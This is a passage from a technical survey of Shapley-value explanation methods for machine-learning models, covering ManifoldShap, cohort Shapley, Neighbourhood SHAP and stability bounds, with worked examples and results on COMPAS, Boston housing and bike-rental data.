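For larger problems, Taufiq and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate cases and provides a lower bound on each case's density. The region where this bound exceeds a threshold is, if anything, too small. Analysts can also train a classifier to tell real cases from altered copies of them, without estimating the density. Sarpong and Commey consider it a drawback that keeping altered inputs on the data manifold requires such an extra model, whose own validity someone must check.

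### What the restriction guarantees

Taufiq and colleagues define a kind of robustness that depends only on how much two models differ inside a region. A value function is strongly T-robust on the subspace $Z$ if, for some fixed number $T$,

$$|f_1(z) - f_2(z)| \le \delta \ \text{ for every } z \in Z \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |v_1(S) - v_2(S)| \le T\delta \ \text{ for every } S.$$

ManifoldShap satisfies this with $T = 1$. Every input it uses lies in $Z$, where the models' outputs differ by at most $\delta$, so the averages of those outputs also differ by at most $\delta$. Each credit therefore changes by at most $2\delta$, however much the models differ outside $Z$.

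Marginal, interventional and conditional values all fail the condition when some real cases lie outside $Z$. Suppose the second model adds $K$ to the output everywhere outside $Z$. The value of the empty coalition is the average output, which rises by $K$ times the probability that a case lies outside $Z$. If that probability is 0.001, $K = 1{,}000$ raises the average by 1. JBShap also fails, because a large enough change in the output affects its values even where the density is small.

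Whether this is a defect in the conditional rule is debatable, because the cases outside $Z$ are rare but do occur. If a bank's model starts making very different predictions for one real customer in a thousand, its average prediction changes, and an explanation measured from that average arguably should change too.

A region defined by a density threshold also satisfies Yeh and colleagues' strong T-robustness, which limits the density-weighted difference between two models. If $|f_1 - f_2|\,p \le e$ everywhere and $p > \tau$ throughout $Z$, the models differ by less than $e/\tau$ inside $Z$, so the condition holds with $T = 1/\tau$.

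This second guarantee can be very loose. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.85, the region that contains 99.9% of the probability has a threshold of about 0.0003, so $T$ is about 3,300. A weighted difference of 0.001 could then change $v(S)$ by as much as 3.3. Raising the threshold tightens the bound but excludes more inputs.

Neither guarantee limits changes to the model inside $Z$, and $Z$ can contain inputs that never occur. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers data spread evenly along the diagonal of a square, where the two features are always equal and range from 0 to 1. Someone can alter the model off the diagonal to produce any desired interventional Shapley values without changing any prediction on the diagonal.

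ManifoldShap can't use the diagonal as $Z$, because a value drawn for the second feature has zero probability of exactly matching the first. The region has to be a band around the diagonal. $v(\{1\})$ then averages the model's outputs across the band, where every input off the diagonal is impossible. This means someone can manipulate the explanation by altering the model within the band. The binary example avoids this problem only because its values repeat.

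### How close the restricted average stays to the interventional one

Many other value functions would also be unaffected by the model's output outside $Z$. To justify theirs, Taufiq and colleagues compare all the value functions that average the model's output over some distribution of records, including marginal, interventional and conditional values. Among those that are robust on $Z$, they look for the one whose distribution is closest to the interventional distribution.

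Their measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose the interventional distribution for a coalition puts probability $q$ outside $Z$. The distribution that a robust value function averages over must put no probability there, because otherwise changing the model outside $Z$ could move the average by any amount. The two distributions' probabilities of falling outside $Z$ differ by $q$, so the distance between them is at least $q$.

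ManifoldShap achieves this minimum. It multiplies the density inside $Z$ by $1/(1-q)$. This adds a total probability of $q$ inside $Z$, so the probability of any event there rises by at most $q$.

Taufiq and colleagues conclude that ManifoldShap is the best approximation to interventional Shapley values among the robust members of the family, but they prove only that none is closer. Any distribution that adds the missing probability inside $Z$ without lowering the density anywhere in it is also at distance $q$, even one that puts all of the added probability around a single record. ManifoldShap has the advantage of preserving the relative frequencies of the records it keeps. Its distribution would be uniquely closest under relative entropy, another standard measure of the difference between distributions.

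The result is also about distributions, and credits can differ a lot when $q$ is large. If the model's outputs are probabilities, restricting the average changes $v(S)$ by at most $q$. Analysts could easily report $q$ for each coalition, since it is the share of splices that the program discards. Readers would then see how much the restriction might have altered the explanation.

### Credit for features the model ignores

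Suppose $f = x_1$, the two features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.85, and $Z$ is the long, narrow ellipse that holds 99.9% of the probability. If only $x_2$ is known, the program draws $x_1$ from its overall distribution and keeps the values that leave the record inside the ellipse. When $x_2 = 2$, these values lie between 0.05 and 3.35. Their average is 0.83, compared with an overall average of 0 for $x_1$, so $x_2$ gets half of the 0.83 difference.

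The interventional credit of $x_2$ is always 0. The other two methods give it the following credit, which doesn't depend on $x_1$ as long as the case lies in $Z$:

| Value of $x_2$ | Splices discarded when only $x_2$ is known | ManifoldShap credit | Conditional credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 15% | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 52% | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 92% | 0.92 | 1.28 |

For ordinary cases, ManifoldShap's credits stay fairly close to the interventional ones. As the case becomes more unusual, the program discards more splices and the credits move towards the conditional ones.

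Taufiq and colleagues prove that a feature the model ignores gets zero credit if $Z$ is a product of separate sets, one for each feature, such as a box, and if the ignored feature's set includes all its values. Whether a record lies in $Z$ then depends only on the other features. But a box drawn around correlated data includes empty corners, so a region of this kind is usually a poor choice for keeping out the strange inputs that the method was meant to avoid.

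They defend the extra credit by comparing $f$ with a model $h$ that equals $f$ inside $Z$ and 0 outside. The model $h$ depends on every feature that helps determine whether a record is in $Z$, so they argue that it would be misleading to give such a feature no credit.

This defence, like the similar one for conditional values, works for the equal binary features. It fails for the ellipse because the model's behaviour inside $Z$ is enough to show that its output does not depend on $x_2$.

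Symmetry holds under a similar condition. If the model is symmetric in two features and they have the same value in the case being explained, they are guaranteed equal credit only if the density and the region are also symmetric in them. A region defined by a density threshold is symmetric whenever the density is.

The total to divide among the features changes as well. The credits add up to

$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X \in Z],$$

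so they measure the distance from the average inside the region instead of the average over everyone. The two averages are almost the same for a classifier whose region holds 99.9% of cases, because outputs between 0 and 1 limit the difference to 0.001. They can be far apart for a model of insurance losses. If it predicts a loss of 100,000 dollars for the one person in a thousand who lies outside $Z$ and 0 for everyone else, the overall average is 100 dollars and the average inside $Z$ is 0.

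A person whose case lies outside $Z$ can't get an explanation, because ManifoldShap applies only to cases inside it. In fraud detection or medicine, the cases outside $Z$ may be the ones that most need explaining. An analyst could enlarge $Z$ to include them, but it would then also include many more splices.

### Tests with altered models

Taufiq and colleagues tested these trade-offs with the same model, $f = x_1$, and the same correlation of 0.85. They also made an altered version that adds $5x_2$ to the output outside the region that holds 99.9% of the data. Both versions had zero measured error on test data. The table shows how often each method ranked $x_2$, which the original model never uses, as the more important feature across 500 cases.

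| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | over 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |
| Averaged JBShap | about 20% | above ManifoldShap |
| Conditional | over 30% | above ManifoldShap |

The results for the original model match what the definitions imply. Exact calculation gives 32% for conditional values and about 6% for ManifoldShap when the region is the true ellipse. Taufiq and colleagues instead estimated the region with an autoencoder.

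The rise from 4% to 10% is odd because the altered model equals the original everywhere inside the region. If ManifoldShap used exactly that region, its credits should not have changed. The increase must come from the estimation, such as a mismatch between two estimates of the boundary or random error in the averages.

The experiment treats the interventional values of the original model as the truth, so conditional values were bound to do badly with correlated features. Comparing ManifoldShap with the interventional rule is more informative because both have the same target. ManifoldShap is slightly less accurate than the interventional rule on the original model, but it loses far less accuracy when the model changes where data are rare.

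A similar test, with a correlation of 0.9, used a classifier that outputs 1 when $x_1$ exceeds 0.5. Changing the classifier outside the region left its test accuracy above 99.5%. After this change, interventional values had the largest errors, and ManifoldShap ranked $x_2$ first least often. Another test used the model $\exp(x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the density, and ManifoldShap ranked $x_1$ first in more than 98% of cases.

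Taufiq and colleagues also repeated Slack and colleagues' attack, which hides a model's bias by making the model behave harmlessly on unrealistic inputs. They used COMPAS, a dataset the news organization ProPublica collected on 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and Communities and Crime, which describes US communities by 128 features. For records inside $Z$, the model's output depended only on race in COMPAS and only on the white share of the population in Communities and Crime. Outside $Z$, it depended only on two invented columns that were strongly correlated with that feature.

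Under interventional, conditional and averaged JBShap values, an invented column was the top feature for more people or communities than race was. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most of them and gave the invented columns no credit.

The attack and the explanation used the same $Z$, which makes this an easy test. ManifoldShap never ran the part of the model that the attacker had added, so it in effect explained a model that used only race. A real auditor wouldn't have the attacker's classifier and would have to estimate a region independently. Wherever the auditor's region extended beyond the attacker's, the disguised outputs would enter the explanation.

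The exact zero for the invented columns is more surprising. The model ignored them inside $Z$, but the region was not a box, so changing them could have moved a record across the estimated boundary. Presumably, changing two columns out of more than fifty hardly ever did.

### The size of the region and errors in the density

A smaller region protects against more changes to the model but moves the explanation further from the interventional one. Taufiq and colleagues measured this with data along a sine curve. They drew $x_1$ from a normal distribution with variance 4, set $x_2$ to $\sin x_1$ plus a little noise, and explained $f = x_1$.

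With no restriction, $x_2$ correctly received zero credit. As the region shrank to 90% and then 85% of the data, the credits for $x_2$ spread out but stayed closer to zero than the conditional credits. At 80%, its credits no longer clustered around zero. That region leaves out a fifth of real cases, a much more drastic restriction than the 99.9% used in the main tests.

Strong dependence between features has a similar effect, even when the region holds nearly all the data. In a test with normally distributed features and a region that held about 99% of cases, raising the correlation to 0.99 made ManifoldShap values almost indistinguishable from conditional values. The region became so thin that one feature's value nearly determined the other's. ManifoldShap therefore offers the least advantage over conditional values when features are most dependent, which is also when splicing produces strange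 records most often.

Errors in the density estimate affected ManifoldShap surprisingly little. Taufiq and colleagues tested this on the task with 50 highly correlated features, where averaged JBShap had mostly failed to rank $x_1$ first. They trained the density model for different lengths of time and counted how often ManifoldShap ranked $x_1$ first.

| Density estimate | Mean squared error of the density | $x_1$ ranked first |
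|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds of training | 395.1 | 79.9% |
| 50 rounds | 220.0 | 78.5% |
| 200 rounds | 63.7 | 80.2% |
| True density | 0 | 81.0% |

ManifoldShap uses the density only to determine whether a record's estimated density is above or below a threshold, which is a percentile of the estimated densities. An estimate that is ten times too high everywhere would therefore give the same region, and errors change the region only if they put records on the wrong side of the threshold.

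Even with the true density, another feature ranked first in 19% of cases. This error comes from the restriction itself, so a better density estimate can't remove it. With 100, 200 and 500 features, ManifoldShap still ranked $x_1$ first in more than 80% of cases, while conditional values and averaged JBShap did so in fewer than half. Interventional values ranked $x_2$ first in more than 90% of cases, although the model uses $x_2$ only outside the region.

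### Regions that follow the model

ManifoldShap has had little visible uptake. Amazon has archived the code that Taufiq and colleagues released, which has five stars and two copies by other users on GitHub. Recent work has mostly used regions for a different purpose, to compare a case only with others for which the model behaves similarly.

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that Shapley values can credit the wrong features even when all the features are independent and no splice is unrealistic. Their example uses one formula when $x_6$ is negative and another when it is positive:

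$$f = \begin{cases} a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 & \text{if } x_6 < 0,\\ a_3x_3 + a_4x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0.\end{cases}$$

For a case with $x_6 < 0$, the output doesn't depend on $x_3$ or $x_4$ unless $x_6$ changes sign. But coalitions without $x_6$ average over both formulas. If each sign is equally likely, $x_3$ is credited with $a_3(x_3 - \mathbb{E}[X_3])/4$. Amoukou and Brunel regard this as an error. The credit is also a reasonable answer to a different question, since someone who didn't know $x_6$ would learn something about the output from $x_3$.

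A density threshold doesn't remove this credit, because inputs with either sign of $x_6$ are common. But ManifoldShap works with any region, and an analyst could choose all the inputs with $x_6 < 0$. Then $x_3$ and $x_4$ get zero credit, but so does $x_6$, because the model's output doesn't depend on it inside that region. The explanation therefore no longer shows that $x_6$ determined which formula applied.

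Amoukou and Brunel's method finds regions automatically but doesn't use Shapley values. It trains a new model without a given feature and measures how much worse the prediction for each case becomes. It then groups cases with similar results and uses each group's average as the explanation for every case in it.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) chooses regions in which marginal and conditional explanations agree. In its example, $x_3$ is either −1 or 1, and $x_4$ varies around the value of $x_3$. The explanations differ for $x_4$ because observing $x_4$ also gives information about $x_3$. Splitting the data by the value of $x_3$ removes the difference, because $x_3$ is then constant in each part and $x_4$ gives no further information about it.

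The method looks for such splits with a decision tree. At each step, it tries several single-feature splits and keeps the one that most reduces the disagreement. The regions are boxes, so combining feature values from two records in the same region always gives another record in that region, and the program never has to discard any. A box can still contain strange combinations of values if its features remain dependent.

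Herbinger and colleagues tested this on hourly bicycle rentals in Washington's Capital Bikeshare scheme, using three types of model. They compared marginal and conditional curves that show how the average prediction varies with one feature. After three levels of splitting, which give at most eight regions, the disagreement between the curves fell to 11% to 16% of its original size. They also compared two measures of feature importance, one that shuffles a feature's values freely and one that preserves its dependence on the other features. The disagreement between these measures fell to between 2% and 5% of its original size. They didn't report the same test for Shapley values, although marginal and conditional Shapley values would also agree if the features within a region were fully independent.

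The approach suits data whose relationships change abruptly, as between working days and weekends. Removing smooth dependence, such as that between two correlated normally distributed features, may take many small regions. Each split also narrows the comparison. If a region contains only the morning hours, the credit for the hour of the day no longer includes the difference between morning and afternoon, which may be what the user wanted to know. The method's memory use grows with the square of the number of cases, and Herbinger and colleagues used 1,000 cases to find their regions.

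## Using only recorded or nearby cases

ManifoldShap requires an analyst to estimate where the data lie and decide which spliced records, which combine values from different cases, are realistic enough to keep. The analyst can instead restrict the cases used for comparison. Cohort Shapley averages the outputs of recorded cases that resemble the explained one, so it never creates an artificial record. Neighbourhood SHAP still splices records but gives the most weight to those close to the explained case.

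Only cohort Shapley completely excludes the model's behaviour on unseen records. But its credits depend heavily on how the analyst defines "similar", and a feature the model doesn't use can receive more credit than one it does.

### Cohort Shapley

Mase, Owen and Seiler (2019), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, begin with a separate similarity rule for each feature. For a yes-or-no feature, a recorded case is similar to the explained case if the two values are equal. For a number, it is similar if the values differ by no more than a chosen cutoff. The cohort $C(S)$ contains every recorded case that is similar to $x$ on all the features in $S$, and the value function is the cohort's average output:

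$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|C(S)|}\sum_{i \in C(S)} f(x_i).$$

The empty coalition's cohort is the whole dataset. No cohort is empty, because the explained case is similar to itself. The method becomes exact matching when all cutoffs are zero.

The program needs the model's output only once for each recorded case. It then marks which cases are similar on each feature, averages the stored outputs for each coalition, and applies the Shapley formula.

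Consider six invented flats and a model that predicts rent as ten times the floor area, ignoring the building's age.

| Flat | Size (m²) | Building age (years) | Predicted rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| B | 55 | 13 | 550 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 600 |
| D | 75 | 14 | 750 |
| E | 80 | 25 | 800 |
| F | 100 | 40 | 1,000 |

The average prediction is 700. To explain flat A, let "similar" mean within 5 m² and within 5 years. Flats A and B are similar in size, with an average of 525. Flats A, B and D are similar in age, with an average of 600. Only A and B are similar on both, so $v(N) = 525$. Averaging over the two orders gives

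$$\phi_{\text{size}} = \tfrac12(525-700)+\tfrac12(525-600) = -125,$$
$$\phi_{\text{age}} = \tfrac12(600-700)+\tfrac12(525-525) = -50.$$

The marginal rule would give −200 to size and 0 to age. Age gets credit here because the newer buildings in the list tend to have smaller flats. The credits add up to −175 instead of −200 because flat B remains in the final cohort, so $v(N)$ differs slightly from the prediction for A.

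Changing the cutoffs moves the credit a good deal:

| Size cutoff (m²) | Age cutoff (years) | Credit to size | Credit to age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −125 | −50 |
| 10 | 5 | −112.5 | −62.5 |
| 30 | 5 | −30 | −70 |
| 5 | 2 | −87.5 | −112.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 |

With a size cutoff of 30, an 80 m² flat counts as similar to a 50 m² one, so learning the size barely changes the average. With an age cutoff of 2, no other building counts as similar in age to A's, so learning the age identifies the flat and reveals its rent. In both cases the feature the model ignores gets more credit than the one it uses.

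### What using recorded cases guarantees

Like exact matching, cohort Shapley gives identical credits to two models that agree on the recorded cases. If their outputs on those cases differ by at most $\delta$, each credit changes by at most $2\delta$, the same bound as ManifoldShap's for its region. An auditor can check this condition by running both models on the recorded cases, without estimating a density. Slack and colleagues' attack therefore fails, because it changes the model only on artificial records.

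*Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) illustrates the guarantee with three yes-or-no features. The combination $(1,1,0)$ is impossible, and the other seven are equally common. One of the paper's models outputs 1 at the impossible combination and 0 everywhere else. At $(0,0,0)$, cohort Shapley gives every feature zero. The marginal rule would replace $x_3$ with 0 in the recorded case $(1,1,1)$, which produces the impossible combination, and would give the features −1/42, −1/42 and 1/21.

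In the same example, a little dependence is enough to give credit to a feature the function doesn't use. For $f = x_1 - 2x_2$, the credit of $x_3$ is zero when all eight combinations are equally common. Removing the one combination raises it to 2/63, or about 0.03. Mase and colleagues regard this as useful for catching proxies in fairness audits, but they agree that telling a loan applicant to change such a feature would be bad advice.

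### Tests on house prices and criminal records

The 2019 paper uses a tree-based model to predict house prices from 13 features of 506 neighbourhoods around Boston. None of the neighbourhoods combines a high crime rate with a large share of land zoned for big lots. Mase and colleagues explained the model's prediction of $28,380 for one neighbourhood with many big lots. Their baseline, which set every feature to its average, had a predicted price of $13,430.

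Crime was the most important feature under the plain baseline rule. Giving the neighbourhood the average crime rate lowered its predicted price to 14.17, but the resulting record was unlike anything in the training data. Crime was among the least important features under cohort Shapley, with a cutoff of a tenth of the range between each feature's 5th and 95th percentiles. Mase and colleagues attribute the difference to unreliable extrapolation.

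That is plausible, but they also point out that requiring similar crime rates removes relatively few neighbourhoods from the cohort. Crime's low credit therefore partly reflects the cutoff and doesn't show that the model makes little use of crime. Zoning received one of the largest credits, although the model hardly uses it, if at all.

Artificial records were less likely than held-out real cases to resemble the training data. At a cutoff of 0.2, over 90% of held-out Boston cases were similar to some training case on all 13 features, compared with about 13% of records made by drawing each feature separately. For Titanic passengers, the figures were 90–96% and 86%. Ordinary SHAP doesn't draw every feature separately, so the Boston figure probably overstates how often it produces unrealistic records.

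The main experiment in the 2022 paper concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. Outsiders can't run the tool, but cohort Shapley needs only its recorded predictions. Mase and colleagues used the records of 5,278 Black and White defendants in Broward County, with five features: gender, age group, number of earlier arrests, whether the charge was a felony, and race, which COMPAS doesn't take as an input.

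Race nevertheless raised the predicted risk of every Black defendant and lowered that of every White defendant. The researchers then explained the tool's errors, defined as the actual outcome minus the prediction. The error is 1 for someone who unexpectedly reoffended, −1 for someone wrongly predicted to reoffend, and 0 for a correct prediction.

| Group | Average credit to race | Average credit to gender |
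|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| White women | 0.042 | −0.082 |
| Black men | −0.037 | 0.018 |
| Black women | −0.031 | −0.083 |

Black defendants therefore reoffended less often than predicted, and White defendants more often. The credit given to race averages −0.036 for all Black defendants and 0.054 for all White defendants, almost exactly the average prediction errors for the two groups (−0.035 and 0.054). Comparing the groups directly would have shown the same difference, so the method adds only a figure for each individual.

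None of this shows that the tool infers race. Mase and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Rudin and others that found no evidence that the tool depends on race except through age and criminal history. Mase and colleagues also say the data are probably inadequate for judging the tool's true merits. Their 2019 paper similarly warns that a large credit for a protected feature is a reason to investigate but not proof of discrimination.

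### Small cohorts and the choice of cutoff

COMPAS suits the method because its five features have only 120 possible combinations, so each has 44 defendants on average. With more features or finer distinctions, many cohorts contain only a few cases. Mase and colleagues accept that averages over such small cohorts may be imprecise, but argue that they are still much better determined than a model's output at an extreme or impossible input.

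They also measure the uncertainty with a Bayesian bootstrap, which gives every case a random weight, recomputes the credits and repeats this 1,000 times. The average credits to race for the COMPAS errors remained clearly different from zero. But the bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty in a cohort with a single member, because its average is the same under any weights. In the flat example with an age cutoff of 2, every repetition would give $v(\{\text{age}\}) = 500$, even though that monthly rent comes from a single flat in a ten-year-old building.

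Sample size can greatly affect the quality of explanations. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) tested how highly explanations ranked known causal variants planted in synthetic genetic data, on a scale where 1 is perfect and chance was 0.018. The paper's cohort method follows a path through cohorts of observed people, whereas integrated gradients follows a straight line through artificial inputs. When the variants' effects didn't simply add up, the cohort method scored 0.57 with 2,000 people and 0.19 with 200, while integrated gradients scored 0.31 and 0.11. Using observed cases helped at both sizes, but the paper warns against identifying individual variants from a sample as small as 200.

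Mase and colleagues concede that choosing the cutoff is a burden, but they defend it as more transparent than training another opaque model to estimate conditional distributions. In a dispute about fairness, people would want to know whom the method compared them with, and experts can debate the similarity rule for one feature at a time. For continuous features, the paper cites statistical work on related problems that found three to ten groups are usually enough.

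This is a good argument for publishing the cutoffs, but the credits are still just as sensitive to them. An analyst could report the explanation under several reasonable cutoffs, as in the table for flat A.

*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) adapts cohort Shapley to large numbers of features. It lets a feature be partly known, so dissimilar cases lose weight gradually instead of dropping out. The program can then track the weighted average as all the features become known together, without evaluating $2^d$ coalitions. The result approximates cohort Shapley, and the method still requires a definition of similarity.

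### Neighbourhood SHAP

In *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021) start from a different problem: SHAP compares each case with the whole population even when the user wants to know how the model behaves near that case. In their example, the model outputs $2x_2^2$ if $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2^2$ otherwise. With $x_2 = 2$, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as $x_1$ passes zero. Marginal SHAP gives $x_1$ the same credit everywhere on one side of the jump. Neighbourhood SHAP gives it less credit farther from the jump, because fewer nearby cases lie on the other side.

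The program splices each background case $x_i$ with $x$ as the marginal rule does, runs the model and takes a weighted average of the outputs:

$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_i w_i(S)\, f(x_S, x_{i,\bar S})}{\sum_i w_i(S)}, \qquad w_i(S) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x_{\bar S}, x_{i,\bar S})^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $D$ is a distance, usually Euclidean distance between features on a common scale, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. A very large $\sigma$ gives the marginal rule. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, all the credits approach zero, because the comparison cases become almost identical to $x$. The credits add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the average output in the neighbourhood.

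The weights depend on the unknown features, whereas nearest-neighbour estimates of conditional values use distance on the known ones. Since a splice differs from $x$ only in its unknown features, $D$ is the distance between the splice and $x$. The method therefore gives little weight to splices far from $x$, but nearby splices may still be impossible.

Often the two go together. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues show data arranged in a ring, where marginal splices fall far from the ring and splices with $\sigma = 0.1$ stay close to it. But the two binary features that are always equal show what can go wrong. With outputs $a$ at $(1,0)$ and $b$ at $(0,1)$, and with $w = e^{-1/\sigma^2}$, the credit of $x_1$ at $(1,1)$ is

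$$\phi_1 = \frac12\left[\frac{w^2}{1+w^2} + \frac{w(a-b)}{1+w}\right],$$

and $\phi_2$ has $b-a$ in place of $a-b$. As the neighbourhood shrinks, $w^2$ falls faster than $w$, so the impossible outputs make up a growing share of the explanation. For the model $f = x_1$ and $\sigma = 1$, the credits are 0.19 and −0.07, although the model ignores $x_2$.

The paper's supplement describes a simpler calculation, a weighted average of baseline Shapley values. Each background case must keep the same weight for every coalition, so the distance must cover all the features. Features the model ignores then get exactly zero credit. But in the binary example, both credits equal the marginal ones multiplied by a common factor, so the split still depends on $a-b$ as much as before. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend rescaling the credits before comparing them with ordinary SHAP values, which would cancel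 that factor.

### Tests of nearby comparisons

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues trained classifiers on four datasets to tell real records from spliced ones. With small neighbourhoods, the classifiers did significantly worse, which suggests that the splices were more realistic. They also repeated Slack and colleagues' attack on the COMPAS data, using an unrelated column to disguise the model's reliance on race. For ten randomly chosen people and $\sigma = 0.5$, the unrelated column had no effect on the explanation, and race received a larger share of the credit than under ordinary SHAP. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and the attacker had not designed the model to deceive this method.

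The bicycle-rental data show why someone might want a local comparison. For one hot hour, temperature's marginal credit was positive, but its credit within a small neighbourhood was negative. Rentals generally rise with temperature (a correlation of 0.47), but among hours about as hot as this one the correlation was −0.08. Both signs can be right, because the hour was warmer than usual and more heat may no longer increase rentals. The correlation of −0.08 is weak evidence for the second reason.

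Small neighbourhoods also make the estimates noisier, because a few background cases carry most of the weight. In the supplement, the standard error of the credit for the hour of the day was about 128 under the marginal rule. Under Neighbourhood SHAP it was as high as 582, and fell to 131 as the neighbourhood grew. One suggested safeguard is to choose the bandwidth $\sigma$ so that the closest quarter of the cases holds no more than three quarters of the weight. Another is to plot the credits over a range of bandwidths, which requires no further model runs because only the weights change.

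The choice of distance is harder to check. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used Euclidean distance throughout but caution that it can mislead when there are many features. They suggest using distances learned by a random forest instead, but this would require the kind of additional model that Mase and colleagues wanted to avoid.

*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) takes locality further by comparing the explained case with a single similar recorded case, such as another house. Features with the same value in both get no credit, since swapping them changes nothing. On house-price data, closer matches generally made the credit for features such as floor area rise more consistently with the feature's value. That makes an explanation easier to accept, but if the model has learned an odd relationship between floor area and price, the explanation should show it.

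## Stability when the input or the model changes slightly

Two nearly identical people can get substantially different explanations even when the calculation uses only realistic records. Conditioning on the known values can make the explanations less stable. A tiny change in one feature can reverse the sign of its Shapley value, even though both inputs are common and the prediction stays the same.

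Lin and colleagues worked out how far Shapley values can move when the input or the model changes. Marginal averages have the better guarantee for changes to the input, and conditional averages for changes to the model.

### Limits on how fast things can change

A model is Lipschitz continuous with constant $L$ if, for every pair of inputs,

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\|,$$

where $\|x-x'\|$ is the straight-line distance between them. Moving the input by 0.1 then changes the output by at most $0.1L$. A logistic regression with coefficients $\beta$ has $L = \|\beta\|/4$, because the curve that turns its score into a probability never has a slope above 1/4. A decision tree has no finite $L$, since its output jumps at every split.

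Sarpong and Commey list the same property as desirable for an attribution method, but apply it to the list of credits instead of the model's output. They also list continuity, a weaker property that rules out jumps in the credits but allows them to change arbitrarily fast.

The bounds for conditional values need two more numbers. $B$ is a limit on the size of the model's output, so that $|f(x)| \le B$ everywhere. For a classifier's probabilities, $B = 1$. $M$ limits how fast the distribution of the unknown features changes as the known values change:

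$$d_{TV}\bigl(p(x_{\bar S}\mid x_S),\,p(x_{\bar S}\mid x'_S)\bigr) \le M\,\|x_S-x'_S\| \quad\text{for every } S.$$

Here $d_{TV}$ is again total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the features are independent, knowing some of them doesn't change the distribution of the others, so $M = 0$. For some distributions, no finite $M$ exists.

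### The bounds for a changed input

The marginal rule fills in the unknown features from the same background rows for both inputs. For each background row, the two completed records differ only in the known features, so the model's outputs differ by at most $L\|x_S-x'_S\|$. The averages over all the rows therefore differ by at most the same amount.

Under the conditional rule, changing the known values also changes the distribution of the unknown features. Changing the known values while keeping the old distribution moves the average by at most $L\|x_S-x'_S\|$, and switching to the new distribution then moves it by at most $2B$ times the total variation distance between the two distributions. The value function therefore has Lipschitz constant $L$ under the marginal rule and $L+2BM$ under the conditional one.

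As with estimation errors, each credit changes by at most twice the largest change in $v$. With $d$ credits, the straight-line distance between the two explanations is at most $2\sqrt d$ times that change:

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\| \le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\|x-x'\| \quad\text{(marginal)},$$
$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\| \le 2\sqrt d\,(L+2BM)\,\|x-x'\| \quad\text{(conditional)}.$$

The factor $2\sqrt d$ is larger than necessary because the credits cannot all move by the full amount at once. Lin and colleagues also bound the change in the explanation by $\sqrt{2/d}$ times the combined change in all $2^d$ coalition values. If no single value changes by more than $\delta$, the combined change is at most $2^{d/2}\delta$, so this second bound is tighter for two to six features. With two features, it limits the change in the explanation to $2\delta$ instead of $2.83\delta$.

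The smallest possible factor is provably $\sqrt{2/d}$ for rules that average a feature's contributions and whose credits add up to the right total. The Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition equal weight, has a smaller factor, but its credits generally don't add up to the right total.

### How loose the conditional bound can be

For normally distributed features, Lin and colleagues derive the formula

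$$M = \tfrac12\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1})-\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the inverse covariance matrix. For two standard normal features with correlation $r$, the eigenvalues are $1/(1-r)$ and $1/(1+r)$, so

$$M = \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{2r}{1-r^2}}.$$

This is about 1.24 at a correlation of 0.85 and 5.0 at 0.99. The guarantee weakens as two features depend more strongly on each other.

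These are upper limits, and the credits may change far more slowly. For $f = x_1$, the conditional credits are $x_1 - rx_2/2$ and $rx_2/2$, which vary smoothly at any correlation. The model's output is unbounded, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but cutting the output off at ±5 makes $B = 5$ and hardly affects the credits of ordinary cases. The bound on how far the explanation can move is then 38 times the distance the input moves at a correlation of 0.85, and 144 times at 0.99. For ordinary cases, the explanation actually moves at most about 1.1 times as far as the input at both correlations.

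When the correlation is exactly 1, $M$ is infinite. An exact calculation would give the same answer, although Lin and colleagues attribute it to a loose inequality in their proof. If two features are always equal, then $x_1$ must be 1 when $x_2 = 1$ and 1.001 when $x_2 = 1.001$. These two conditional distributions have no outcome in common, so their total variation distance is 1 however close the two values are. The inequality does matter at lower correlations. At a correlation of 0.85, the exact rate is about 0.64, roughly half of what the formula gives.

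The deeper problem is that total variation distance doesn't measure how far the probability has moved. For normal features, a tighter bound is easy to get. Changing the known feature by $\Delta$ shifts the distribution of the other by $r\Delta$ without changing its shape. Each record from before the change can therefore be paired with a shifted record $\sqrt{1+r^2}\,\Delta$ away, so the conditional average changes by at most $L\sqrt{1+r^2}\,\Delta$. This bound is never more than about $1.41L\Delta$ and doesn't depend on $B$.

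### An explanation that jumps

This argument requires the distribution to shift gradually, which some distributions don't do. Let $X_1$ be uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and let $X_2$ be either 1 or −1. The probability that $X_2$ is 1 is 0.9 when $X_1$ is positive and 0.1 when $X_1$ is negative. For example, $x_1$ could be how far someone is above or below the pension age, and $x_2$ whether they receive a pension. The model is $f = x_2$, so its output doesn't depend on age once $x_2$ is given.

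| Input | Expected output given only $x_1$ | Conditional credits | Marginal credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.01, 1)$ | 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0 and 1 |
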